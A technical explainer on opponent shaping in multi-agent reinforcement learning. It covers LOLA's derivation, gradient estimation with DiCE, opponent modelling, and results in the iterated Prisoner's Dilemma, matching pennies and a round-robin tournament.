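# Opponent Shaping and Learned Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

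## The Prisoner's Dilemma and why independent learners defect

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A player using one of these methods considers how its behaviour changes what the other player learns, and tries to steer that learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA.

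The standard test for opponent shaping methods is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Programs that each improve their own score and ignore the other's learning usually end up defecting, even when the game repeats and cooperation could give them higher scores. Opponent shaping is meant to prevent this.

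### The one-shot game

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first in each cell. Each payoff can be read as years in prison with a minus sign in front.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

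If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defection is one point better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than any alternative whatever the opponent does.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player −2. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each −1, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could get 0 by defecting.

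In the table, a player's payoff is −2, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Evolutionary biologists study the same game as the donation game, with a cost c = 1 and a benefit b = 2. Their version adds 2 to every payoff, which doesn't change either player's best choice, so their results also apply here.

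All this assumes that one player's choice cannot influence the other's. This is false when the players are programs that can read each other's code or, in the more familiar case, when they play each other again.

### The repeated game

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and see the outcome of each round. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count, with a payoff t rounds ahead weighted by γ to the power t. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the game continues for another round. Foerster and colleagues set γ = 0.96, which means 25 rounds on average under this interpretation, because cooperation needs a long horizon. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is last. If they did, defection would dominate in that round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

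A strategy for the repeated game can depend on the whole history, but most work on opponent shaping in this game uses memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). Foerster and colleagues justify this restriction with a theorem of Press and Dyson, who proved that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the game to be played as a memory-one game.

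Tit-for-tat is a memory-one policy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, so its five probabilities of cooperating are 1, then 1, 0, 1, 0. A policy that always defects has all five set to 0.

With both policies fixed, the game is a Markov chain on four states, and nobody needs to simulate it to know what it pays. Player 1's expected discounted return is

V¹ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r¹

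The vector p₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round (the superscript ᵀ writes it as a row). P is a 4 × 4 matrix in which each row gives the probabilities of the next outcome, given the last one. For example, after a round in which player 1 cooperated and player 2 defected, the chance of mutual cooperation is player 1's CD probability times player 2's DC probability, because player 2 sees that round as DC. I is the identity matrix, and r¹ = (−1, −3, 0, −2) lists player 1's payoffs in CC, CD, DC and DD. The inverse is the sum of the series I + γP + γ²P² + …, which has one term per round, so p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹ lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. One entry of P has a reversed sign in the appendix to the LOLA paper; *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) prints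 the matrix correctly.

Returns are hard to interpret directly because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 25. Multiplying a return by 1 − γ gives the normalised return, an average payoff per round on the same scale as the table.

A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round (DC) and −2 in every later round (DD). The discounted visits are 1 to DC and γ/(1 − γ) = 24 to DD, so the return is 24 × (−2) = −48, and the normalised return is −48 × 0.04 = −1.92. This is worse than the −1 from always cooperating, because the gain from the first defection is much smaller than the discounted loss from the punishment that follows.

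Comparing the losses and gains from cooperation leads to the same conclusion. Against tit-for-tat, each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, so it increases the total discounted payoff whenever 2γ > 1. At γ = 0.96, always cooperating is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium. Two players who always defect also form one.

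The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, almost any average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Some pattern of play must be able to produce those payoffs, and each player must get more than it could guarantee for itself. The theorem circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) covers the case in which players discount the future.

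In the game above, a player can guarantee itself at least −2 per round by always defecting. Some equilibria above that floor are very unequal. Suppose the players cooperate in three rounds out of five, and in the other two player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 then averages −0.6 and player 2 averages −1.8. Patient players can sustain even this, because player 2 still does better than −2. Equilibrium analysis therefore does not determine whether two learners will end at −1 each, at −2 each or somewhere unequal. The outcome depends on how they learn and where they start.

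### What a naive learner does

The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Gradient ascent takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and steps again. A naive learner applies this to its own return:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Here θ¹ are player 1's parameters (its five probabilities or the numbers that generate them), θ² are player 2's, δ is the step size, and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ¹ only. Player 2 simultaneously updates θ² in the same way, using its own return.

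Players in this report maximise returns. Some papers have them minimise losses instead, which are returns with the sign flipped. For example, *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives mutual defection a normalised loss of 2 and tit-for-tat a loss of 1, which are returns of −2 and −1 here.

A naive learner's gradient accounts for how the opponent's current policy reacts to the learner's moves, since those reactions are part of V¹. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the gradient reflects the punishment that would follow a defection. But it doesn't account for the fact that θ² will also change after this step, and that the change will depend on θ¹.

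In the one-shot game, if player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y, player 1's expected payoff is −2 + 2y − x. The derivative with respect to x is −1 everywhere, so gradient ascent lowers x until it reaches zero.

The repeated game is more interesting, because the gradient can point either way. Consider an opponent that cooperates with probability q(C) after the learner cooperates and q(D) after it defects. An act of cooperation costs the learner 1 now. It raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round by q(C) − q(D), which is worth 2γ(q(C) − q(D)). The learner's return therefore rises with the amount it cooperates only if

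q(C) − q(D) > 1/(2γ)

At γ = 0.96 the right-hand side is about 0.52. The gap is 1 against tit-for-tat, so the gradient favours cooperation. Against an opponent that chooses its move by coin toss every round, the gap is 0 and the gradient pushes the learner towards defection, as in the one-shot game. If q(C) and q(D) are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap is large enough to favour cooperation in only about 11 per cent of cases.

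Two naive learners who start from random policies are therefore both likely to begin by cooperating less, which makes matters worse for both. Once q(C) falls below 0.52, the gap between it and q(D) cannot be wide enough to give the other learner a reason to cooperate. Near tit-for-tat, each player's reciprocity instead gives the other a reason to keep cooperating. Naive learners can therefore stay close to this equilibrium, but they seldom reach it. Foerster and colleagues report that randomly initialised learners following their exact gradients defect with high probability.

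Work on evolution supports the same conclusion. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, computed the gradient of a memory-one strategy's payoff against a copy of itself, at 6,561 evenly spaced points in the space of such strategies. All four conditional probabilities of cooperating were falling at 3,269 of the points, about half, and all four were rising at 1,424. Their game had no discounting, and the cost of cooperating was only a tenth of the benefit. In LOLA's game the cost is half the benefit, so the region that leads to defection is probably larger there.

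McAvoy and colleagues simulated the game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each selfish learner repeatedly tried a small random change to its policy and kept the change if its own payoff went up. These learners are similar to naive learners, except that they don't follow a gradient. Of 100,000 pairs with random starting policies, about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection.

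Naive learners can also fail to settle on any equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues show this with a two-parameter game in which one player controls x and receives −xy, while the other controls y and receives xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, but with step size δ, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + δ², so the players spiral outwards for any δ > 0.

### Q-learners, and an exception

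Many of the early experiments used Q-learning instead of gradients. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run return for each action in each state, and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state.

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested a variety of Q-learners against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but all had difficulty against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this difficulty partly to the other learner's changing behaviour and partly to its lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Learners with longer histories, lookup tables and longer periods of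 exploration did best. These results fit the gradient analysis fairly well, because it is easy to learn to cooperate with a player that reciprocates, but two new learners have not yet learned to reciprocate.

However, *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners can start from always defecting and learn a cooperative policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The learner's starting estimates have to be optimistic, meaning higher than the returns it could actually get. Mutual defection then lowers the estimated value of defecting until it falls below that of cooperating.

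The proof covers self-play, in which a single table controls both players. When there is no exploration and play begins from mutual defection, the two copies always make the same move. The learner therefore never sees one player defect while the other cooperates, and in effect it compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to small amounts of exploration. Two separate learners can make different moves, so the proof does not apply to them.

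Whether Pavlov can sustain cooperation also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov answers a defection with one round of mutual defection, which deters defection only if the discount factor γ exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Foerster and colleagues' payoff table, both quantities are 1, so γ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The theorem shows that independent learners can cooperate in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, but it does not cover the one for which LOLA became known.

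These self-play learners do not settle on tit-for-tat under any payoffs. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, which in LOLA's game is worth about −1.47 per round to the player who retaliates first. That player would get −1 per round by cooperating instead. A learner that improves its choice in every state, including states it reaches only by accident, will therefore abandon tit-for-tat.

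McAvoy and colleagues also tested how learners can escape mutual defection. When both players began by always defecting, two selfish learners never escaped, because cooperating with a player who always defects only lowers one's own payoff. They then replaced one of the two with a learner that tries to raise the sum of the payoffs when these are nearly equal, and to reduce the difference between them when they are not. This learner begins to cooperate occasionally, even though doing so lowers its own payoff. By cooperating conditionally, it can reach a policy that makes cooperation the selfish player's best reply, and the selfish player then learns to cooperate. These pairs reliably escaped mutual defection.

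## How LOLA changes a player's gradient

A LOLA player maximises only its own return, unlike the learner that escaped mutual defection in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations. It calculates that return after the opponent's next learning step, which depends partly on the LOLA player's own policy. The player's gradient therefore has an extra term, which moves the player towards policies that steer the opponent's learning in a direction that raises the player's return.

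### Deriving the rule

Foerster and colleagues assume that the opponent is a naive learner. Player 1 then predicts that player 2's next step will be

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to player 2's parameters, and η is the opponent learning rate, the step size that player 1 assumes for player 2. Player 2's step depends on θ¹ because its best direction depends on how player 1 plays.

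A naive learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA player instead improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return once player 2 has taken the predicted step. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion (the value at the current point plus the slope times the distance moved) gives

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹ + η (∇₂V²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The added term is the dot product of two gradients with respect to player 2's parameters. ∇₂V² is the direction in which player 2 will update those parameters, and ∇₂V¹ is the direction of change that would benefit player 1 most. The product is positive when the angle between them is less than 90°.

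Both directions depend on θ¹, so differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives three terms by the product rule:

∇₁V¹ + η (∇₁∇₂V¹) ∇₂V² + η (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹

Each ∇₁∇₂ is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for each of player 1's parameters and a column for each of player 2's. For two memory-one policies, it is 5 × 5. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) calls the three terms "naive", "anticipate" and "shape".

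The naive term, ∇₁V¹, is the gradient from the previous section, which treats player 2 as fixed.

The anticipation term, η (∇₁∇₂V¹) ∇₂V², corrects the naive gradient for player 2's upcoming policy update. It treats the predicted update as fixed and adjusts player 1's policy to suit it.

The shaping term, η (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹, pushes player 1 toward parameters that change player 2's update in player 1's favor. The matrix ∇₁∇₂V² shows how a small change in each of player 1's parameters would alter player 2's gradient. Multiplying it by ∇₂V¹ shows how much player 1 would gain from that alteration.

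The shaping term vanishes if player 1 cannot affect player 2's gradient. This happens in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where player 2's gradient is −1 whatever player 1 does. The anticipation term is also zero, so LOLA reduces to naive learning. In the repeated game, player 1's reciprocity determines whether player 2's gradient points towards cooperation or defection, so the shaping term can be nonzero.

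The players update simultaneously, so player 2 calculates its next step from player 1's old policy and can respond to the new one only a step later. Letcher and colleagues point out that LOLA's derivation instead treats player 2's next step as a response to the policy that player 1 is now choosing. LOLA therefore counts an influence that player 1 does not yet have.

### Three versions of the rule

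Foerster and colleagues did not use all three terms. They held ∇₂V¹ constant while differentiating, which removes the anticipation term, on the grounds that LOLA is about shaping the opponent's learning. They left the effect of including it to future work. Their 2018 rule is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ [∇₁V¹ + η (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹]

Letcher and colleagues restored the anticipation term, which their more stable method needs. (The naive and anticipation terms without the shaping term make up an older rule, LookAhead.)

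It is also possible to skip the expansion and differentiate V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) directly. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this "exact" LOLA, as opposed to "Taylor" LOLA. The exact gradient is

∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) + η (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

Player 1 now evaluates both of its own gradients at player 2's predicted parameters, so the first part already includes the anticipation effect.

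| Version | Terms | Where player 1 evaluates the gradients of V¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 rule | naive, shaping | player 2's current parameters |
| Full first-order rule | naive, anticipation, shaping | player 2's current parameters |
| Exact rule | all three effects, without expansion | player 2's predicted parameters |

The full first-order rule and the exact rule differ only by terms in η² and higher powers, which are negligible if η is small. But experimenters often choose a large η because a small one leaves the shaping term too weak to matter. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use the exact rule throughout, and say that in their experience it gives better and more consistent results and is easier to program.

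Papers call all three versions LOLA, so a result about "LOLA" in Hutter or in Zhao and colleagues is not strictly a result about the 2018 rule. The version studied and the 2018 rule can lead to different outcomes even in a very simple game.

### A reduced repeated game

The following game is an illustration. Its numbers are direct calculations, not results from a published experiment.

Suppose player 2 has no memory and cooperates with probability q in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 has cooperated and with probability b after player 2 has defected. Player 1's overall rate of cooperation is then

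p = qa + (1 − q)b

With the payoffs from the previous section and no discounting, the average payoffs per round are

V¹ = −2 − p + 2q and V² = −2 − q + 2p

Player 1's naive gradient is −q for a and −(1 − q) for b, because each act of cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by one point and a applies only in the fraction q of rounds that follow a cooperation. Player 2's gradient is −1 + 2(a − b), so it learns to cooperate only if a − b exceeds 1/2, which is the condition from the previous section with γ = 1. Two naive learners who start from a = b = q = 1/2 never meet this condition, and a, b and q all fall.

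Suppose player 1 uses the 2018 rule while player 2 stays naive. Player 1's payoff changes with q at the rate 2 − (a − b), and player 2's gradient changes with a at the rate 2 and with b at the rate −2. The shaping term therefore adds 2η(2 − (a − b)) to the gradient of a and subtracts the same amount from the gradient of b, which pushes player 1 to reward cooperation and punish defection.

At the starting point the gradient of a is −1/2 + 4η, so a rises only if η exceeds 1/8. With η = 1/4 and both players taking steps of size 0.1, play begins as follows.

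| Step | a | b | q | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 0.592 |

Player 2 moves towards defection in all three steps, but more slowly each time. Its first step is the same as against a naive learner, which is the delay that Letcher and colleagues describe. The shaping term lowers Player 1's payoff at first, from −1.5 to about −1.66 over the first two steps. After the third step, a − b is above 1/2, and q starts to rise.

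The players then overshoot and spiral in to a resting point at a = 1/2, b = 0 and q = 3/4. Here player 1 gets −0.875 per round, better than under mutual cooperation, and player 2 gets −2, no better than under mutual defection. Player 1 is extorting player 2, rewarding cooperation just enough to keep player 2 cooperating and taking the larger share. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) also reports extortion in experiments that matched players who account for the other's learning with naive learners.

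As η increases, the extortion first gets worse. At η = 1/3, q reaches 1 and player 1 gets −0.5, while player 2 still gets −2. Above η = 1/3, player 1 becomes more generous. At η = 0.4 the payoffs are −0.75 and −1.5, and when η is 1/2 or more, the players settle at a = 1, b = 0 and q = 1. Player 1 is then playing tit-for-tat, and both players get −1.

This generosity comes from a mistaken prediction. When q is 1, player 2 is already cooperating fully, but the shaping term still includes a benefit from raising q. Player 1 could earn −0.5 by keeping a just above 1/2, but a large η makes it raise a further. Nothing in its objective favours an equal split. Player 2 also cannot retaliate in this example, so it cannot show what happens between two LOLA players with memory.

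The anticipation term changes the numbers. At the starting point, with η = 1/4, player 1 predicts that q will fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Cooperating after a cooperation will then cost it less often, so the term adds 1/4 to the gradient of a, and it subtracts 1/4 from the gradient of b. The resting point for η = 1/4 is the same as before, because the anticipation term is proportional to player 2's gradient, which is zero there. For larger η the outcomes differ. With η = 1/2, the 2018 rule leads to tit-for-tat, while the full first-order rule settles at a = 3/4 with payoffs of −0.75 and −1.5, and needs an η of at least 1 to reach tit-for-tat. (The exact rule coincides with the full first-order rule in this game, because V¹ is linear in q.)

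### What LOLA has to know

A naive learner can estimate its gradient from its own payoffs alone by trying different actions, but LOLA also needs four pieces of information about the opponent.

- **The opponent's parameters, θ².** Player 1 evaluates every term at these parameters, and it differentiates with respect to them. It must know how player 2 stores its policy as well as how player 2 behaves.
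- **The opponent's payoffs.** These enter through V², without which player 1 cannot predict which way player 2 will move.
- **The opponent's learning rule.** LOLA assumes naive gradient ascent. If two LOLA players meet, each is wrong about the other.
- **The opponent's step size.** Player 1 uses an assumed value, η.

The last of these, η, is more of a choice than a fact. Willi and colleagues call it the look-ahead rate and note that it may differ from the opponent's actual learning rate. In the example above, player 1 assumed a rate of 1/4, while player 2 used 0.1. Hutter treats the choice of η as part of the strategy of whoever deploys the player. An η close to zero gives a naive learner, and one well above the opponent's true step size corresponds to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead.

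The right η also depends on how the opponent stores its policy. Suppose player 2 in the example stored q as a logit, a number on an unbounded scale that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. At q = 1/2, q changes only a quarter as fast as the logit. This factor enters the shaping term twice, making the term 16 times smaller. Player 1's a would then rise only if η were above 2, instead of above 1/8. Values of η from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

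These requirements are easy to meet when one experimenter trains both players in a simulation. They are much harder to meet when separate parties build the players, especially if those parties are competing, and Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary's parameters are usually hidden. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which studies players built from large language models, similarly describes LOLA as assuming a known learning rule, relying on noisy higher-order derivatives, and considering only the immediate effect on the opponent's next update.

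### Estimating the gradient from play

With memory-one policies, a player can calculate every derivative from the formula for V¹ in the previous section. Most games have no such formula, so the player has to estimate the derivatives from sampled episodes.

The standard method for a single learner, the policy gradient, estimates the gradient of the return from the scores of the learner's actions. An action's score is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, and it shows how to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The method multiplies each payoff by the sum of the scores of the actions that came before it, then averages over many episodes.

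Foerster and colleagues extend this to the mixed second derivative. The probability of an episode is a product of player 1's action probabilities, player 2's action probabilities and the probabilities of whatever the environment does. Player 1's parameters affect only its own action probabilities, and likewise for player 2. Differentiating once with respect to each player's parameters therefore brings out one set of scores for each player:

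∇₁∇₂V² = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r²ₜ S¹ₜ (S²ₜ)ᵀ ]

Here r²ₜ is player 2's payoff in round t (the superscript labels the player), S¹ₜ is the sum of player 1's scores up to and including round t, and S²ₜ is the same sum for player 2. The sums leave out actions after round t because those actions cannot affect that round's payoff. Player 1 estimates ∇₂V¹ in the same way, from its own payoffs and player 2's scores, and multiplies the two estimates to get the shaping term.

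The estimator is correct on average, but individual samples vary a lot. Suppose a = q = 1/2 in the reduced game, and each sample is one move by player 2 and player 1's reply. If both cooperate, player 2 gets −1 and both scores are 2, so the sample is (−1)(2)(2) = −4. If player 2 cooperates and player 1 defects, player 2 gets −3 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the sample is (−3)(2)(−2) = 12. If player 2 defects, player 1 doesn't use a, and the sample is 0. The average is 2, which is the true second derivative, but the standard deviation is 6. Player 1 would need 3,600 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

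Subtracting a baseline, such as the average payoff, from each payoff reduces the noise without changing the samples' average. With a baseline of −1.5, the samples become 2, 6 and 0, and 600 of them are enough. Foerster and colleagues include a baseline in their formula for the first-order gradient but not in the one for the second-order term. Longer episodes add more noise, because both sums of scores grow with the number of rounds and the estimator multiplies them together. This noise is probably why they used batches of 4,000 episodes.

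*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) offers a more convenient way to obtain these derivatives. Deep learning software differentiates functions automatically, and the usual way to get a policy gradient is to give it a stand-in function with the correct first derivative. This function treats the sampled payoffs as fixed numbers, which omits their dependence on the parameters, so differentiating it a second time can lose terms. In one of the paper's examples, the true second derivative is −4 but the usual method gives −2.

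DiCE multiplies each payoff by exp(τ − ⊥τ), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all of both players' actions so far, and the software treats ⊥τ as a constant when differentiating. This factor always equals 1, so it leaves the payoffs unchanged, but its derivative is the sum of the scores. The software can differentiate it repeatedly without losing terms.

The resulting method, LOLA-DiCE, is a sampled form of the exact rule:

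1. Player 1 simulates episodes with both current policies.
2. It uses them to calculate player 2's naive step, while the software keeps track of how that step depends on θ¹.
3. It can repeat this to look several steps ahead.
4. It simulates new episodes against the updated opponent and differentiates its own return through the whole calculation.

With batches of only 64 episodes, LOLA-DiCE learned to cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, while the original policy-gradient version did not learn stably. The experiment had only five runs per method, and it doesn't isolate the benefit of the new estimator because LOLA-DiCE also includes the anticipation effect and avoids the Taylor expansion.

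Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA-DiCE players cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both got low payoffs.

The first version of DiCE could not make full use of a critic, a learned estimate of future payoffs that makes gradients less noisy. *Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) rewrote the objective to fix this. A critic introduces some bias if its estimates are wrong, and the new objective lets the user choose how much bias to accept in exchange for less noise. Zhao and colleagues used Loaded DiCE in all their experiments with sampled episodes.

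### Fitting a model of the opponent

All of these estimators still use player 2's parameters, because player 1 needs player 2's scores. If the parameters are hidden, player 1 can try to infer them from what player 2 does. Foerster and colleagues choose the parameters that make the observed actions most likely:

θ̂² = argmax Σₜ log π²(u²ₜ | sₜ)

Here u²ₜ is player 2's action in round t, sₜ is the state in which it acted, and π² is the probability the model assigns to that action. Player 1 uses θ̂² in place of θ² in the LOLA rule. Because player 2 keeps learning, player 1 continually updates the model on the most recent play.

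For a memory-one opponent, this means counting how often player 2 cooperated after each outcome. A hundred observations of an outcome give a standard error of at most 0.05, but some outcomes may be rare. If both players defect 95 per cent of the time regardless of the past, mutual cooperation occurs in only one round in 400, so player 1 would need about 40,000 rounds to see it a hundred times. Yet player 2's response to mutual cooperation is one of the things player 1 most needs to know if the two are to sustain it.

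If the opponent is a neural network, player 1 also cannot recover its opponent's actual parameters however long it watches, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour (for example, one can reorder the units in a layer). Foerster and colleagues say that the fitted model adds noise and bias to the gradient. Zhao and colleagues call LOLA "ill-specified" in this setting, because two models that predict identical behaviour can give player 1 different updates.

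Foerster and colleagues' players also learned to cooperate with fitted models, although less reliably than with the true parameters. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) is therefore a little too strong in describing LOLA-type methods as demonstrated only with full access to the opponent's parameters or derivatives.

A fitted model replaces only one of the four pieces of information. Player 1 still has to know player 2's payoffs and assume a learning rule and a step size. In LOLA-DiCE, player 1 also needs a simulator to play practice episodes against the model. Zhao and colleagues assume that the player knows exactly how the environment works, but note that it could in principle learn a model of the environment instead.

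## What LOLA agents learned in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated zero-sum game called matching pennies, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. In most of these experiments both players used the same learning rule, so the LOLA results come mainly from LOLA players playing each other.

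### Tit-for-tat in the iterated game

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA players and pairs of naive learners, with 50 runs for each kind of pair. All the players had memory-one policies. The researchers used exact gradients in one version of the experiment, and in the other they estimated the gradients from sampled episodes and updated the policies only between batches.

| Players | Gradients | Play consistent with tit-for-tat | Normalised return (standard deviation) |
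|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA | exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive | sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA | sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

Foerster and colleagues do not define the tit-for-tat percentages, which makes the figures easy to misread. They cannot be the share of runs that ended in tit-for-tat, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had learned it, the naive learners' average return would have been about −1.8.

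The percentages are more likely to be the share of the five states (the first round and the four possible outcomes of the last round) in which both players do what tit-for-tat would do. Two players who always defect score 20 per cent, because they both match tit-for-tat only in the state after mutual defection. The 20.8 per cent for exact gradients would follow if 49 naive pairs always defected and one pair learned to cooperate, matching tit-for-tat in three states. This mixture also gives the reported average return and standard deviation. So naive learners probably almost never learned tit-for-tat.

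The returns better indicate how much the players cooperated. With these payoffs, a pair's average return is −2 plus its average rate of cooperation, so LOLA players cooperated about 94 per cent of the time with exact gradients and 83 per cent with sampled ones. These rates give early rounds more weight because the returns are discounted. The large standard deviation with sampled gradients suggests that most of those pairs cooperated almost fully while a minority ended near mutual defection.

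Most LOLA pairs with exact gradients learned to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. If one player defected while the other cooperated, the defector went back to cooperating and the victim defected once in return. This matches tit-for-tat rather than Pavlov, under which the defector would defect again.

Zhao and colleagues later repeated the experiment with payoffs that differ from the originals only in scale and by a constant. They used the exact rule instead of the 2018 rule, and chose the step sizes that worked best. These are the average probabilities of cooperating at the end of 20 runs, with the player's own last move first:

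| State | Tit-for-tat | LOLA | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| CC | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| CD | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| DC | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| DD | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zhao and colleagues also observed that if the policies start close to random and the assumed opponent learning rate η is large enough, every LOLA update makes cooperation more likely after the opponent has cooperated and less likely after it has defected. If the step size δ is also large, the players soon reach tit-for-tat. They then almost never visit the states in which a player has defected, so changing what they would do there has little effect on their returns. This probably explains how they can stay at tit-for-tat even though it is not a best reply in every state.

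Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated this result in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Using exact gradients and the original payoffs, they got −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners. But this setting is favourable, with five parameters per player and no sampling noise. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA often fails to learn tit-for-tat in the same game when neural networks generate the five cooperation probabilities.

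### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The players have nothing to gain from cooperation, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

With exact gradients, naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic policies, which are easy to exploit, and never matched the equilibrium, while LOLA players matched it in 98.8 per cent of cases. With sampled gradients, naive learners matched it in 13.2 per cent of cases and LOLA players in 93.2 per cent. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA player anticipates that if it moves away from equal probabilities to exploit its opponent, the opponent could exploit it after the opponent's next learning step.

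The same learning rule led agents to reciprocate in a game where reciprocity benefits them and to play randomly in a game where an opponent can exploit any pattern. This shows that LOLA does not simply push agents towards cooperation.

### The round-robin tournament

Foerster and colleagues also matched LOLA, using exact gradients, with four older learning algorithms:

- **A naive Q-learner** is an ordinary Q-learner that ignores the other player.
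- **A joint-action Q-learner** estimates a value for each pair of actions and keeps track of how often the opponent chooses each one.
- **Policy hill-climbing** gradually shifts a randomised policy towards the action with the highest estimated value.
- **WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast")** also changes its policy gradually, but takes smaller steps when it is winning and larger ones when it is losing.

Every pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. Foerster and colleagues conclude that LOLA shaped what the other algorithms learned.

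The tournament only moderately supports that conclusion. None of LOLA's four opponents tries to influence another player's learning. The field also had no fixed tit-for-tat player. Sandholm and Crites had found that Q-learners learn to cooperate with such a player, so a player can do well against Q-learners without adjusting its policy to steer them. To separate the two explanations, one could fix LOLA's final policy and train the same opponents against it from the start.

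Lee and colleagues tested whether their own method, DUOS, produces cooperation by changing its policy during training. DUOS uses a learning rule that they found by training instead of deriving by hand. By the end of training against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds. When DUOS instead played its final policy unchanged from the first match onward, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent. DUOS's changing policy therefore produced the cooperation. The 2018 tournament has no equivalent test for LOLA.

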